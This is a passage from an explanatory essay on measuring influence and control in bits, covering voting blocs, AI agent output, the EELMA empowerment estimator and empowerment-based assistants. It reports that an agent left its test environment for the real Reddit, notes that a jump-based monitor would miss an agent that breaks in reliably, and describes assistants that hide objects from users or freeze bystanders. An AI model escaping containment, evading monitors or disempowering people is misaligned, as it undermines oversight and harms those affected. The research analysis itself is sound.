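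Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, analysed such cases by treating two agents as senders who share one channel. They compared total capacity, the most information the agents can pass to the outcome if they choose independently, with joint capacity, the most they can pass if they coordinate. In the company, total capacity is 0.5 bits and joint capacity is 1 bit.

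Coordination often helps much less. Suppose Ana and Ben each control one of two identical bulbs in a porch light, and a neighbour can see only whether the porch is dark, dim or bright. Each has 1 bit if the other leaves their bulb alone. If they choose independently, they can pass at most 1.5 bits, and the porch is then dim half the time because two of the four combinations make it dim. If they coordinate so that dark, dim and bright are equally common, they can pass log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

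Their choices then share 0.082 bits of mutual information, but their capacity rises by 0.085 bits. Capdepuy and colleagues had expected the gain never to exceed the amount of coordination, and could not fully explain why it does here. They also computed capacities for a large sample of channels in which two agents had two actions each. Coordination at most doubled the capacity in these channels, but this does not prove that the limit holds for all such channels.

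Coordination also doesn't let the agents send more information of their own. If Ana and Ben vote according to a memo, someone who has read the memo learns nothing from their decision. Capdepuy and colleagues proved that two agents can't send more than their total capacity once we discount what a shared plan already reveals. The extra influence comes from the plan, so it matters who wrote it.

The researchers grouped channels by how much the agents interfere with each other. Two people with a lamp each don't interfere, so they have a total of 2 bits, and coordinating can only reduce this. In a hall with a switch at each end, the two people have a total of 1 bit whether or not they coordinate, but knowing the other's choice can increase how many bits each of them passes. On the porch and in the company, coordinating raises the total.

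A small change in what the agents can do may move them from one group to another. Capdepuy and colleagues placed two agents side by side in a row of tiles and had them move at the same time. If each can only move left or right, they have 2 bits with or without coordination, even though they sometimes collide. If each can also stay put, they have 2.5 bits when they choose independently and 2.58 when they coordinate. With two empty tiles between them, they can't collide in one step, and they have 3.17 bits either way.

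When agents don't coordinate, each one's actions can act as noise for the others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* measures each agent's capacity with the others' actions treated as noise. By the earlier formula for a motor, an agent with g = 1, P = 1 and a noise variance of 1 has a capacity of 0.5 bits. If another agent's movements add a variance of 3 to the same outcome, the capacity falls to 0.161 bits. This calculation assumes that the other agent moves independently of the first. An opponent who sees each action and reverses it could cut the capacity to zero.

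### Voting as a bloc

People who vote together can gain influence at the expense of everyone else. Suppose five people vote by majority, each by tossing a coin. Each is pivotal 37.5 percent of the time and so has 0.375 bits of control. If three of them first hold a private vote and then all vote for the side that won, their bloc always wins. Each member is pivotal in the private vote half the time, so each has 0.5 bits of control and the two outsiders have none. The average across all five falls to 0.3 bits. *Voting Power of Teams Working Together* (2013) cites a proof by the statistician Andrew Gelman that, when votes are random, average voting power is highest under a simple popular vote and lower under any system of coalitions.

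In a large electorate, even a small bloc can be powerful. Suppose 100 of 1,000,001 voters agree to vote the same way and everyone else tosses a coin. The bloc decides the result 8 percent of the time, almost exactly the sum of its members' individual chances of doing so. But a bloc of 2,000, only 0.2 percent of the electorate, decides it 95 percent of the time. Adding its members' individual chances would give 160 percent, and a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

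The two measures also grow at different rates. The bloc of 100 has 100 times one voter's chance of being pivotal and 100 times the control. But if it settles its vote by tossing a single coin, its informativeness is about 10,000 times as high, because informativeness depends on the square of that chance.

Other voting rules share majority voting's weakness. *Influences in Mixing Measures* (2023) considers rules under which gaining a vote never hurts a candidate and both candidates have a real chance of winning. In a large enough electorate of n voters, some coalition only slightly larger than n/log n can almost always decide the result, and that is a shrinking fraction of the electorate as n grows. This holds even if voters influence one another to a limited extent.

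These calculations assume that the other voters are evenly divided. If they lean one way by 51 to 49, their expected margin is about 20,000 votes, and a bloc of 2,000 has almost no chance of overturning it.

### When is a figure large?

One way to judge a figure in bits is to divide it by the entropy of the outcome. An actor who passes 0.189 bits to a 1-bit election result determines 19 percent of it in this sense. The share is useful for comparing actors who affect the same outcome, but it depends heavily on how much detail the outcome includes. Specifying the microscopic state of one gram of water at room temperature would take about 4 × 10^23 bits, and the 400 gigabits that humanity might select in a second are a trillionth of that.

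The share can also make a trivial influence look complete. Suppose an official alone decides whether each application succeeds, and approves 999 in every 1,000 at random. Each result has only 0.011 bits of entropy, but the official determines 100 percent of it. Anyone who reports a share should therefore give the number of bits too.

We can also compare the amount of control someone has with the amount a task requires. This comes closest to answering the reader who asked about the 400 gigabits, because he also asked whether any important task would clearly require more. For one person, the answer can be definite. Someone limited to 10 bits per second can't control a machine whose errors double 20 times a second, because that takes more than 20 bits per second, but 10 is plenty if the errors double once a second.

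Even a group with enough bits in total has to divide up the work. Zheng and Meister put the information in a human genome at no more than 6 billion bits, or 2 bits for each of 3 billion positions. One person choosing every position at 10 bits per second would need 19 years. Humanity, at 80 gigabits per second, could supply the same number of bits in less than a tenth of a second. But if nobody had assigned the positions beforehand, each person would first have to learn which one was theirs. That would take about 31.5 bits, or more than 3 seconds, before they could make a 2-bit choice.

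A task can also need far fewer bits than its size suggests. One person could turn off a trillion lamps with a single switch if someone had wired them together. Making a separate choice for each lamp every second would take 1,000 gigabits per second, which is more than people could manage. The number of bits a task needs depends on the equipment as well as the goal, so we can't state it for people whose goals we don't know.

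We can also compare an actor with its rivals, which works best when they play the same game by the same rules. According to Zheng and Meister, machines may play against people in StarCraft tournaments only if they are slowed to a rate of action that humans can sustain. A higher rate would give the machines more choices per second in the same situations. Having more choices can also help with defence, as it did for the caretaker, who needed a different turn for each direction in which the wind could leave the aerial.

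When rivals have different roles, the one with more bits may still lose. Suppose a parliament can pass any one of 1,024 bills, which gives it 10 bits, and a president can only sign or veto the bill, which gives the president 1 bit. If parliament can't override a veto, the president can keep the existing law whichever bill parliament passes. But the president can't choose among the bills, so a president who wants a particular new law depends on parliament to pass it.

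## Measuring the influence of AI systems

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a web browser. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens per second and chooses each from a vocabulary of 100,000. Each token carries at most log₂ 100,000 = 16.6 bits, so the agent can put out at most about 1,700 bits per second, compared with about 10 bits per second for a person.

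In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said that roughly 30,000 agents run at once on its main internal platform. At the assumed speed, these agents could together produce 50 million bits per second, the same output as 5 million people.

### Why output is a poor guide to influence

These figures are upper limits that an agent would reach only by picking every token at random, which produces gibberish. Readable English carries about 1 bit per character, so an agent writing 100 tokens per second, at about four characters per token, conveys about 400 bits per second. An agent that always writes its most probable next token conveys 0 bits to anyone who knows the model and its input.

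The limit also depends on how the developer divides text into tokens. Doubling the vocabulary to 200,000 adds 1 bit per token, or 100 bits per second, even if the agent does the same work.

Adding up the influence of several agents also assumes that their choices are independent, as it did for people. But agents that run on the same model and receive the same instructions may write much the same thing.

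Most importantly, the count leaves out what happens to the text. One agent can delete a company's database with a ten-token command, which carries at most 166 bits, while another can write a 10,000-token report that carries up to 166,000 bits and that nobody reads. To rank the two agents by influence, we have to look at what their actions changed.

### Estimating influence from an agent's logs

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) presents EELMA, a method that estimates an agent's effective empowerment from records of what it saw and did. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's actions carry about later states under the policy it actually follows, rather than the best possible policy.

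For a current state s, an action a and a later state s*, effective empowerment is the average of

log₂ [P(s*|s, a) / P(s*|s)]

over everything the agent does and encounters. The later state lies a random number of steps ahead. If there is a one in ten chance of stopping at each step, it is about ten steps ahead on average.

An agent that always acts the same way in a given state scores 0, like the person who leaves four switches off. Song and colleagues therefore gave their agents many different goals so their behaviour would vary. The estimate uses only the states and actions, not the goals or whether the agent reached them.

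The probabilities are hard to estimate by counting when states are described in text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would be counted as different states. EELMA uses a language model to turn each description into a short list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. It then uses the contrastive method described earlier, learning to pick the true later state from a set that includes states from other runs. It does this once given only the current state and once given the action as well, and subtracts one score from the other.

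Suppose an agent in a hall is equally likely to take either of two doors, and the room behind each door accounts for one eighth of all the later states in the logs. Knowing that the agent was in the hall raises the probability of each room from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, which is worth 2 bits. Knowing which door it took raises the probability of the room behind that door to 1, a factor of eight, which is worth 3 bits. The choice of door therefore contributed 1 bit. Subtracting the 2 bits prevents the agent from getting credit for where it started.

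An appendix to the paper describes the estimate as a lower bound, but the estimate can be too high because it is the difference between two underestimates. It is too high if the score without the action falls further below its true value than the score with the action does.

A common cause can also raise the score, as it did for the disconnected switch at dusk. Suppose half of an agent's tasks end on page A and half on page B, and the agent scrolls up at the start of every A task and down at the start of every B task. The scrolling has no effect on which page the agent ends on, but it carries 1 bit of information about that page.

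### Tests with known answers

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two small games where they could calculate effective empowerment directly. In one, an agent moved around a grid of 25 cells with boxes in the way. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moved four disks between three rods without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates ranked the states in nearly the same order as the direct calculation, with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match.

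The rankings also make sense. An agent confined to two cells by boxes had very low empowerment, and an agent that could push the boxes had more empowerment than an agent that could only walk around them. In the Tower of Hanoi, states with all the disks on one rod scored lower than states with the disks spread out. A player has only two legal moves when all the disks are on one rod, and three otherwise.

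The researchers then had a small language model reword the descriptions. Direct counting was off by about 0.30 bits in the grid and 0.44 in the tower puzzle, while EELMA was off by 0.05 and 0.13. In an appendix, however, EELMA's average for the reworded tower puzzle is 0.025 bits, when the true average is 0.295. If both results weighted the same states equally, the typical error would have to be at least 0.27 bits, the gap between those averages, not 0.13. The grid result is therefore more convincing. A language model asked to estimate empowerment from a definition and sample moves did far worse, giving answers 10 to 25 times too high.

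Effective empowerment fell sharply in both games when Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason in writing before each move, from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the tower puzzle. Letting the agent remember three previous steps raised it from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits in the tower puzzle. As the researchers added boxes or disks, effective empowerment fell further below the capacity, which they computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. The agents used less of the control available to them, and their rewards also fell.

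### Agents on websites

The next test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a photo printer. Song and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and o3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Newer models have replaced all of them, so the results are useful for judging the measure but not today's agents.

The researchers report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between effective empowerment and reward on three of the four sites. They found no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop. They suggest that agents there could already reach the pages they needed but failed because they reasoned badly about prices.

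The high correlations deserve some caution. If we rank four models twice without ties and the rankings differ at all, the correlation can't exceed 0.8. The published values must therefore come from more than one data point per model or from a different calculation. The reward also shrinks the longer an agent takes. GPT-4o had higher empowerment than o3 on every site and earned more of this reward, but o3 completed slightly more of the 655 tasks (99 compared with 92).

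When the researchers pooled all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation fell to 0.39. With 16 independent pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about 13 percent of the time. One reason for the drop is that sites differ in how much an action can change. For example, o3 scored 0.55 bits on the shop and GPT-4o scored 0.46 on the shop's administration site, although GPT-4o earned more reward. Figures from different sites therefore can't be compared directly.

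Simpler measures did worse in the pooled comparison. For example, the variety of pages an agent visited had a correlation of 0.16 with reward. An agent can visit many pages by clicking at random, but effective empowerment rises only if different actions lead to predictably different places.

### The moment an agent logs in

Song and colleagues also asked whether the measure could detect when an agent gains access to something important. They changed the shop's administration site so that agents had to find a username and password on another page and type them in. GPT-4o did this in 137 of 182 runs when it could remember its previous step, and in none of 20 runs without memory. GPT-4o mini failed in all 182 of its runs.

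Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, perhaps because a correct username achieves nothing until the password is also right. An action can't really carry negative information, so the average for invalid details is too low by at least 0.094 bits, about a quarter of the gap between the two averages.

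The researchers suggest using such jumps to monitor agents, since nobody has to list the dangerous actions beforehand. But the size of a jump depends on how surprising the action is. Suppose an agent can open the administration pages only by entering a valid password. If it enters one half the time, doing so makes it twice as likely to reach those pages as before, which scores 1 bit. If it enters one 98 percent of the time, the score is only 0.03 bits, although it gains the same access. Someone who watches only for jumps would therefore be most likely to miss the agent that breaks in most reliably. Comparing how much an agent can do before and after the login would avoid this problem.

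### When a high score is misleading

On the copy of the discussion site Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B did poorly at its tasks but had about as much empowerment as GPT-4o mini and o3. Song and colleagues found that it had left the copy in 43 of 106 runs, usually for the real Reddit. This let it reach a wide range of pages, none of which helped with the task.

The score arguably measures influence correctly, though it is misleading as a measure of skill. An agent that leaves its test environment can affect more things than an agent that stays inside, and whoever is responsible for containing it would want to know when this happens.

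The failure on τ-bench is harder to defend. In this customer service test, agents call software tools to look up and change bookings or orders. The researchers compared three sizes of Qwen2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In the airline tasks, empowerment rose with size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. In the retail tasks, where the models succeeded only 3 to 7 percent of the time, the smaller models had higher empowerment. They made up many different invalid tool calls, which produced a range of error messages.

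Suppose an agent makes up eight tool names, uses them equally often, and each time gets an error message that repeats the name. Its actions carry 3 bits about the text it sees next and 0 bits about the customer's order. Ignoring differences in wording, as EELMA learns to do, doesn't fix this if the messages differ in meaning. The analyst has to choose a better outcome to measure, such as the shop's database instead of the agent's screen. All eight calls have the same effect on the database, so the score is 0.

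### Helping someone whose goal is unknown

Researchers have also built AI assistants that try to increase the empowerment of the person they work with, so that the assistant can help without knowing what the person wants.

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, compared this approach with the more common one of inferring the person's goal. In their simulation, heavy blocks trapped a person who was trying to reach a particular cell, and an assistant could move the blocks. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre of the grid with a block on each side:

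| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the goal from two candidates, one of them correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infer the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infer the goal, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increase the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

When goal inference failed, the assistant had usually put a block on the cell the person wanted. The person then waited next to it, which gave the assistant no further evidence about the goal, and neither made progress. Increasing empowerment avoided this but was slower, because the assistant cleared paths the person didn't need.

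Calculating empowerment exactly was too slow for a study in which real people steered a simulated spacecraft, so Du and colleagues simulated random actions and measured how widely the final states varied. People landed more often with help based on this measure, but variance is only a rough substitute for empowerment and can rank two people's control in the wrong order. In a 10-metre corridor, someone who can reach only the two ends has 1 bit of control and a variance of 25, while someone who can stop at every metre has 3.46 bits and a variance of 10.

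Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) introduced the term effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and trained assistants to increase it. An assistant learned from the person's actual behaviour, using a contrastive estimate like the one EELMA later adopted, so it could ignore options the person never used. It was rewarded for bringing about states in which the person's actions would make more difference. The researchers report that their method beat earlier ones on harder versions of the block puzzle and also worked in Overcooked, a game in which players cook together.

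They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees the person at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person is equally likely to want any mixture of states, can eventually reach every state, and chooses better actions more often than worse ones. However, a person with low effective empowerment may still be getting everything they want.

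In the version of the proof that Song and colleagues sketch, the effect of any one action on the distant future fades away. The action and the future are still connected because the person's goal shapes both. The link between empowerment and reward therefore comes from the same kind of common cause that produced the 1 bit for the useless scrolling.

Using the person's actual behaviour also gives an assistant that maximises only this figure an incentive to make that behaviour less predictable, even when this inconveniences the person. If someone always keeps the kettle in the same one of four cupboards, their choice of cupboard each morning never varies, so it carries 0 bits. If the assistant hid the kettle in a different cupboard each night, the person would have to open cupboards at random, and their first choice could carry 2 bits about which cupboard is open a moment later.

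### Writing only the predictable part

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to assistants that suggest code as a programmer types. Such assistants often write a long block that starts well and then guesses wrong about what the programmer wants. The researchers trained theirs to write the predictable part and stop.

For each training example, they cut a program off at a random point and used a language model to estimate how probable the actual continuation was. They kept the longest opening stretch of the continuation whose combined probability stayed above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent and the next four tokens have probabilities of 99, 95, 90 and 50 percent. The first three have a combined probability of 85 percent, and adding the fourth lowers it to 42 percent. The assistant therefore learns to suggest three tokens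 and leave the fourth to the programmer.

What a person types next can't carry more information about the finished program than its own entropy. Predictable text has little entropy, so the person loses little effective empowerment by letting the assistant write it. But entropy is only an upper limit, and a variable's name may be hard to predict yet make no difference to what the program does. Predictable text can also matter a great deal, as with a setting that prevents data loss and that programmers almost always choose.

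Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistant on 554 competition problems, with a second language model as the programmer. With Google's Gemma 3 as the programmer and a small Llama model as the assistant, the pair solved 17.6 percent of the problems, compared with 7.0 percent for the best alternative training method. With a larger Llama model as the programmer, the success rate with the Llama assistant was 28.2 percent, compared with 17.0 percent for the best alternative. With one of the Qwen assistants, it was 21.8 percent compared with 19.8 percent, a difference within the margin of error. The average improvement given in the abstract is 192 percent over a fine-tuned baseline (one trained further on example code), but the largest such improvement in the paper's tables is 191 percent.

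The researchers then asked 18 people to try two assistants on a Python problem, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was the trained assistant, and the other was an untrained model that could suggest at most 20 tokens. For this study, they lowered the threshold to about 6 percent, so the trained assistant's suggestions went well beyond what was obvious.

| | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
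|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

People clearly preferred the assistant that interrupted less. They still rejected more than nine in ten of its suggestions, and because it made fewer, each person accepted about 17, compared with 21 from the untrained model. Neither test measured how much the programmers' choices affected the finished program. The results support stopping early as a way to make an assistant more pleasant and more accurate, but they are only indirect evidence that it increases empowerment.

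### People the assistant isn't helping

An assistant that gives one person more control can take control away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small grids containing a user, a bystander, an assistant and some boxes. The assistant learned to help the user, and the researchers measured the bystander's empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander's total empowerment over the run was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

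They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and trained each assistant in two ways. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment:

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

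More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Being able to move any box gave the assistant that maximized the user's empowerment more ways to help without getting in the bystander's way. Being able to freeze the bystander made little difference to that assistant, but the assistant that inferred the user's goal used this ability constantly. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment assistant's calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

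Some assistants harmed the bystander by standing on the bystander's goal, or by using boxes to create a narrow gap and then standing in it. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them would not help the user. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends on the baseline. The researchers compared the assistant with a random one, which would sometimes have moved the box by chance, so the bystander did worse than under that baseline but no worse than with no assistant at all.

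The researchers' method of estimating empowerment also limits what the figures cover. The published algorithm looks three steps ahead and assumes that everyone, including the assistant, moves at random after one person's first move. The estimate therefore reflects a box that the assistant has already put in the way, but not that the assistant is ready to block whatever the bystander tries next.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues used 110 layouts in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that increased only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. For those 106 layouts, the researchers trained another assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached their goal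 more often, but the user reached theirs significantly less often.

Adding the two figures doesn't always protect the bystander. Suppose closing a door would take the user from 4 options to 16 and the bystander from 2 options to 1. The sum would rise from 2 + 1 = 3 bits to 4 + 0 = 4 bits, so the assistant would close the door and leave the bystander with no choice. It would leave the door open if each of the bystander's bits counted for more than two of the user's, but someone has to choose that weight because the measure doesn't determine it.

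## Options that differ in worth, and goals a person can reach

A diner with a severe nut allergy reads a menu of eight dishes, all of which contain nuts. She decides which dish the waiter brings, so she has 3 bits of control over what is on her plate. The restaurant next door serves two dishes, one with nuts and one without. She has only 1 bit of control there, but she can order a dish that she can eat.

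Capacity ranks the two restaurants in the wrong order for her because it treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. It also doesn't measure whether a person knows how to get the outcome they want.

### Ranking menus by counting

Economists and philosophers have studied similar problems since Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked which of two menus gives a person more freedom. They started from three axioms, which Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, restates:

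- All menus with only one option offer the same freedom.
- A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one they share, doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu proved that the only consistent ranking that satisfies all three axioms is the one based solely on the number of options. They called this principle "naive".

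An example with two menus, one of tea and coffee and the other of milk and juice, shows why it follows. Tea alone offers the same freedom as milk alone, so with coffee added to both, tea and coffee must offer the same freedom as milk and coffee. Coffee alone offers the same freedom as juice alone, so with milk added to both, milk and coffee must offer the same freedom as milk and juice. The two original menus therefore offer the same freedom. The same steps work for any two menus of the same size, and because two options offer more freedom than one, a longer menu always offers more freedom than a shorter one.

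When every action has one certain result, capacity ranks menus in the same order as a plain count does, since log₂ n rises with n. The theorem covers only that order, so it gives no reason to prefer bits to the count.

Foster weakened the axioms to find out which one matters most. If an extra option only has to leave freedom no lower than before, one other ranking becomes possible, which treats all menus as equal. If we also drop the rule about removing a shared option, we can count options up to some maximum and ignore the rest. With a maximum of three, a menu of 50 dishes offers no more freedom than a menu of three. But none of these rankings depends on what the dishes are. Foster traces this to the axiom that all one-option menus are equal, which implies that a person whose only possible job is one they love has as much freedom as a person whose only possible job is one they hate.

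### Taking account of value

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected that a person's freedom also depends on how valuable their options are. *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings* (Costella, 2023) reports that his work led to many rankings of freedom based on people's preferences.

The simplest of these scores a menu by its best option. It ranks the restaurant with two dishes first, as it should, but having a choice adds nothing to the score. Foster gives the example of Jill, a graduate whose favourite job is civil engineering. If only the best option counts, Jill is as free when civil engineering is the only job open to her as when she can choose it from a wide range.

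Sen suggested using preferences to supplement a ranking by freedom of choice. *Ranking Opportunity Sets on the Basis of their Freedom of Choice* shows that the combined ranking is transitive only if the person's own preferences already agree with the freedom ranking. A ranking is transitive if, whenever A ranks at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, A also ranks at least as high as C. Without that agreement, the combined ranking can still place A above C whenever A is above B and B is above C, but A and C may not tie when both tie with B.

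Preferences can also change to fit what is available. In Costella's example, Bob would rather be a doctor than a farmer, until a new government bans medical education and he comes to prefer farming. If we rank his situations by whether they include his favourite job, the ban reduces his measured freedom and his change of mind restores it. Counting his options avoids this problem, because he goes from two options to one, or from 1 bit to 0, however he feels about farming.

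Some philosophers and economists would instead use the preferences Bob could reasonably hold, but they disagree about what those are. Costella argues that Bob's actual preferences are enough if we use them to judge whether an option adds to his ability to express what he cares about. To express himself by choosing a job, he needs other jobs he can turn down.

### When nobody knows what the person wants

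A measure that ignores value makes most sense when we know nothing about what the person values. Suppose there are ten jobs, and someone is equally likely to rank them in any order. A list of eight of them has an 80 percent chance of including the person's favourite, while a list of two has a 20 percent chance. Counting options therefore ranks the lists correctly, even for someone who cares only about getting their favourite.

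Foster describes a more general method that the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed. It assigns a probability to each set of preferences the person might have, then averages the value of the menu's best option over them. If every order of preference is equally likely, this method can reduce to Pattanaik and Xu's count.

We can't defend the diner's 3 bits this way, because we know she doesn't want nuts. But we can use that knowledge to define the outcomes. If we treat all dishes with nuts as a single outcome, "nothing she can eat", the menu of eight gives her 0 bits and the menu of two gives her 1 bit. An analyst who knows only a little about someone's goals can often fix the worst errors by merging outcomes like this before computing the capacity.

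### Measuring freedom by what people choose

Suppes (1996), in *The nature and measurement of freedom*, proposed measuring the freedom of an election or a market by the entropy of the shares the options actually receive. A tie between two candidates scores 1 bit, and an election with one candidate scores 0. Among the US presidential elections for which he had the popular vote, the freest by this measure were in 1860 and 1912, with 1.87 bits each. The least free was Lyndon Johnson's victory over Barry Goldwater in 1964, with 0.98 bits.

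For repeated choices, Suppes measured freedom as the uncertainty that remains about a person's next choice when we know their last one. He applied this to data on 264 people who chose among eight soft drinks on several days. The drinks' long-run shares have an entropy of 2.63 bits, but people often picked the same drink again, which reduces the remaining uncertainty to 1.85 bits. For US car buyers in 1985, divided among Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and foreign makers, the remaining uncertainty was 1.84 bits. By this measure the two markets were about equally free, although people could choose among eight drinks (3 bits) and only four kinds of car (2 bits).

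Suppes's measure depends on what people actually choose, so it is closer to exercised influence than to capacity, and it has a similar weakness. If 90 percent of voters freely choose the same candidate after an open campaign, the election scores only 0.469 bits. Suppes saw some merit in this objection, but he thought such a one-sided result would be surprising in a very free process. Results are also much easier to measure than campaigns.

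The score can also be high when nobody has any choice. If an official assigns people by lottery to eight jobs in equal numbers, the shares have an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy would be the same if people had chosen the jobs themselves in those numbers. Suppes would not call the assigned people free, because he considered individual autonomy central to freedom, but he acknowledged that entropy does not identify causes.

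A close race between two candidates with identical policies scores 1 bit, even though it gives voters no real choice. Suppes addressed this by grouping candidates into types according to the properties that matter to voters. Both candidates then belong to one type, and the election scores 0 bits.

He also suggested giving more weight to more important types, but his formula produces strange results. With two types weighted 0.9 and 0.1, it gives 2.32 bits when everyone votes for the less important type, even though a unanimous vote has an entropy of 0.

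### Two levers without labels

A diner can get any dish on the menu by asking for it, but people often don't know which action leads to which result. Suppose one lever opens a sluice gate, an identical lever closes it, and both always work. The capacity is 1 bit, since anyone who sees the gate afterward can tell which lever was pulled. But if the levers have no labels, a person who wants the gate open will pull the right one only half the time.

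The gap can be much larger. With 1,024 unlabelled buttons that each have a different result, the capacity is 10 bits, but a newcomer gets the result they want one time in 1,024.

If we treat the wiring as an unknown part of the starting state, as we did for the person who couldn't see whether the lamp was on, the capacity of the two levers is 0 bits. That figure becomes too low after one pull, because the pull shows the person what both levers do.

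### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham developed a measure that depends on how likely a person is to reach each of their possible goals. They introduced it in Heitzig and Potham (2025), *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, and derived a revised version from axioms in Heitzig and Potham (2026), *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. They want AI systems to preserve and increase people's power without having to guess what anyone currently wants. The calculation goes like this:

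1. List the goals the person might have. Each goal is a set of states that would satisfy it, such as all those in which the gate is open.
2. For each goal, predict how the person would act if they had it, and work out their chance of reaching it.
3. Reduce that chance by a fixed factor for each step of delay.
4. Raise the result to a power, ζ (the Greek letter zeta), which is greater than 1 if reliability matters.
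5. Add up the results for all the goals, and take the base-2 logarithm.

If C(g) is the chance of reaching goal g after any reduction for delay, the person's individual power is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ.

Suppose a person has two labelled levers, each of which works as intended 90 percent of the time, and we ignore delay. With ζ = 1, the sum is 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, and the person's power is 0.85 bits. With ζ = 2, the sum is 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62, and their power is 0.70 bits. The capacity is 0.53 bits, as for the loose light switch.

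The table compares this with three other situations. In the third row, the person chooses between a coin toss that gives outcome A or B and another that gives C or D, so they have a 50% chance of reaching whichever of the four outcomes is their goal.

| Situation | Capacity | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labelled levers that always work | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two labelled levers that work 90% of the time | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
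| A choice between two coin tosses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two unlabelled levers that always work | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Heitzig and Potham use the coin tosses to explain why ζ should be greater than 1. They consider a person who can choose between two certain outcomes more powerful than one who can choose only between two coin tosses, but with ζ = 1 the two people would score the same.

Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2 for symmetry. A person who can choose freely among k outcomes scores log₂ k. If each outcome instead has a 1 in k chance whatever the person does, the score is (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k when ζ = 2. If one outcome is certain whatever the person does, the score is 0. They suggest interpreting the negative score as nature having all the power, and the score of 0 as neither nature nor the person having any.

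The argument from symmetry doesn't establish how much reliability matters to anyone. The four-way dial that lands on the chosen setting 81 percent of the time scores 1.70 bits with ζ = 1, 1.39 with ζ = 2 and 0.78 with ζ = 4, while a perfect two-way switch scores 1 bit for any ζ. The switch scores higher than the dial once ζ exceeds about 3.3, so someone who can't tolerate errors should use a higher value.

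Negative scores occur in these examples only because the final outcomes are the only goals. The 2026 definition also requires the current state to satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps the score from falling below 0. If the gate starts half open and "half open" counts as a goal, the unlabelled levers score log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits with ζ = 2, and labelled levers that always work score log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. Scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same list of goals.

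The logarithm comes from an axiom that power over independent situations should add up. If a person has two separate pairs of levers, and each lever works 90 percent of the time, they have four joint goals, each with an 81 percent chance of success. With ζ = 2, they score 1.39 bits, twice the score for one pair.

The dial gets exactly the same score, although the two devices fail differently. When the levers fail, one of the two results is usually still right. Capacity reflects this difference, at 1.06 bits for the levers and 0.997 for the dial. Heitzig and Potham's score counts near misses only if the list of goals includes them.

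### How the score compares with capacity

Heitzig and Potham proved that, with ζ = 1, a person's power is always at least the capacity, under these conditions:

- One person makes a single choice, which leads to a final outcome.
- Each possible final outcome is a separate goal, and there are no others.
- The person always picks the action with the best chance of reaching their goal.

The proof uses the fact that, for any reference distribution, capacity can't exceed the largest KL divergence of any action's results from that reference. To build the reference, we take the highest probability that any action gives each outcome and divide these probabilities by their sum, Z. No action can make an outcome more than Z times as likely as it is under this reference, so no action's divergence can exceed log₂ Z. Capacity therefore can't exceed log₂ Z, which is the person's power with ζ = 1. For the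 levers that work 90 percent of the time, Z is 1.8.

With a higher ζ, the guarantee is weaker. Power is then at least as high as

max [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) H(S|A)],

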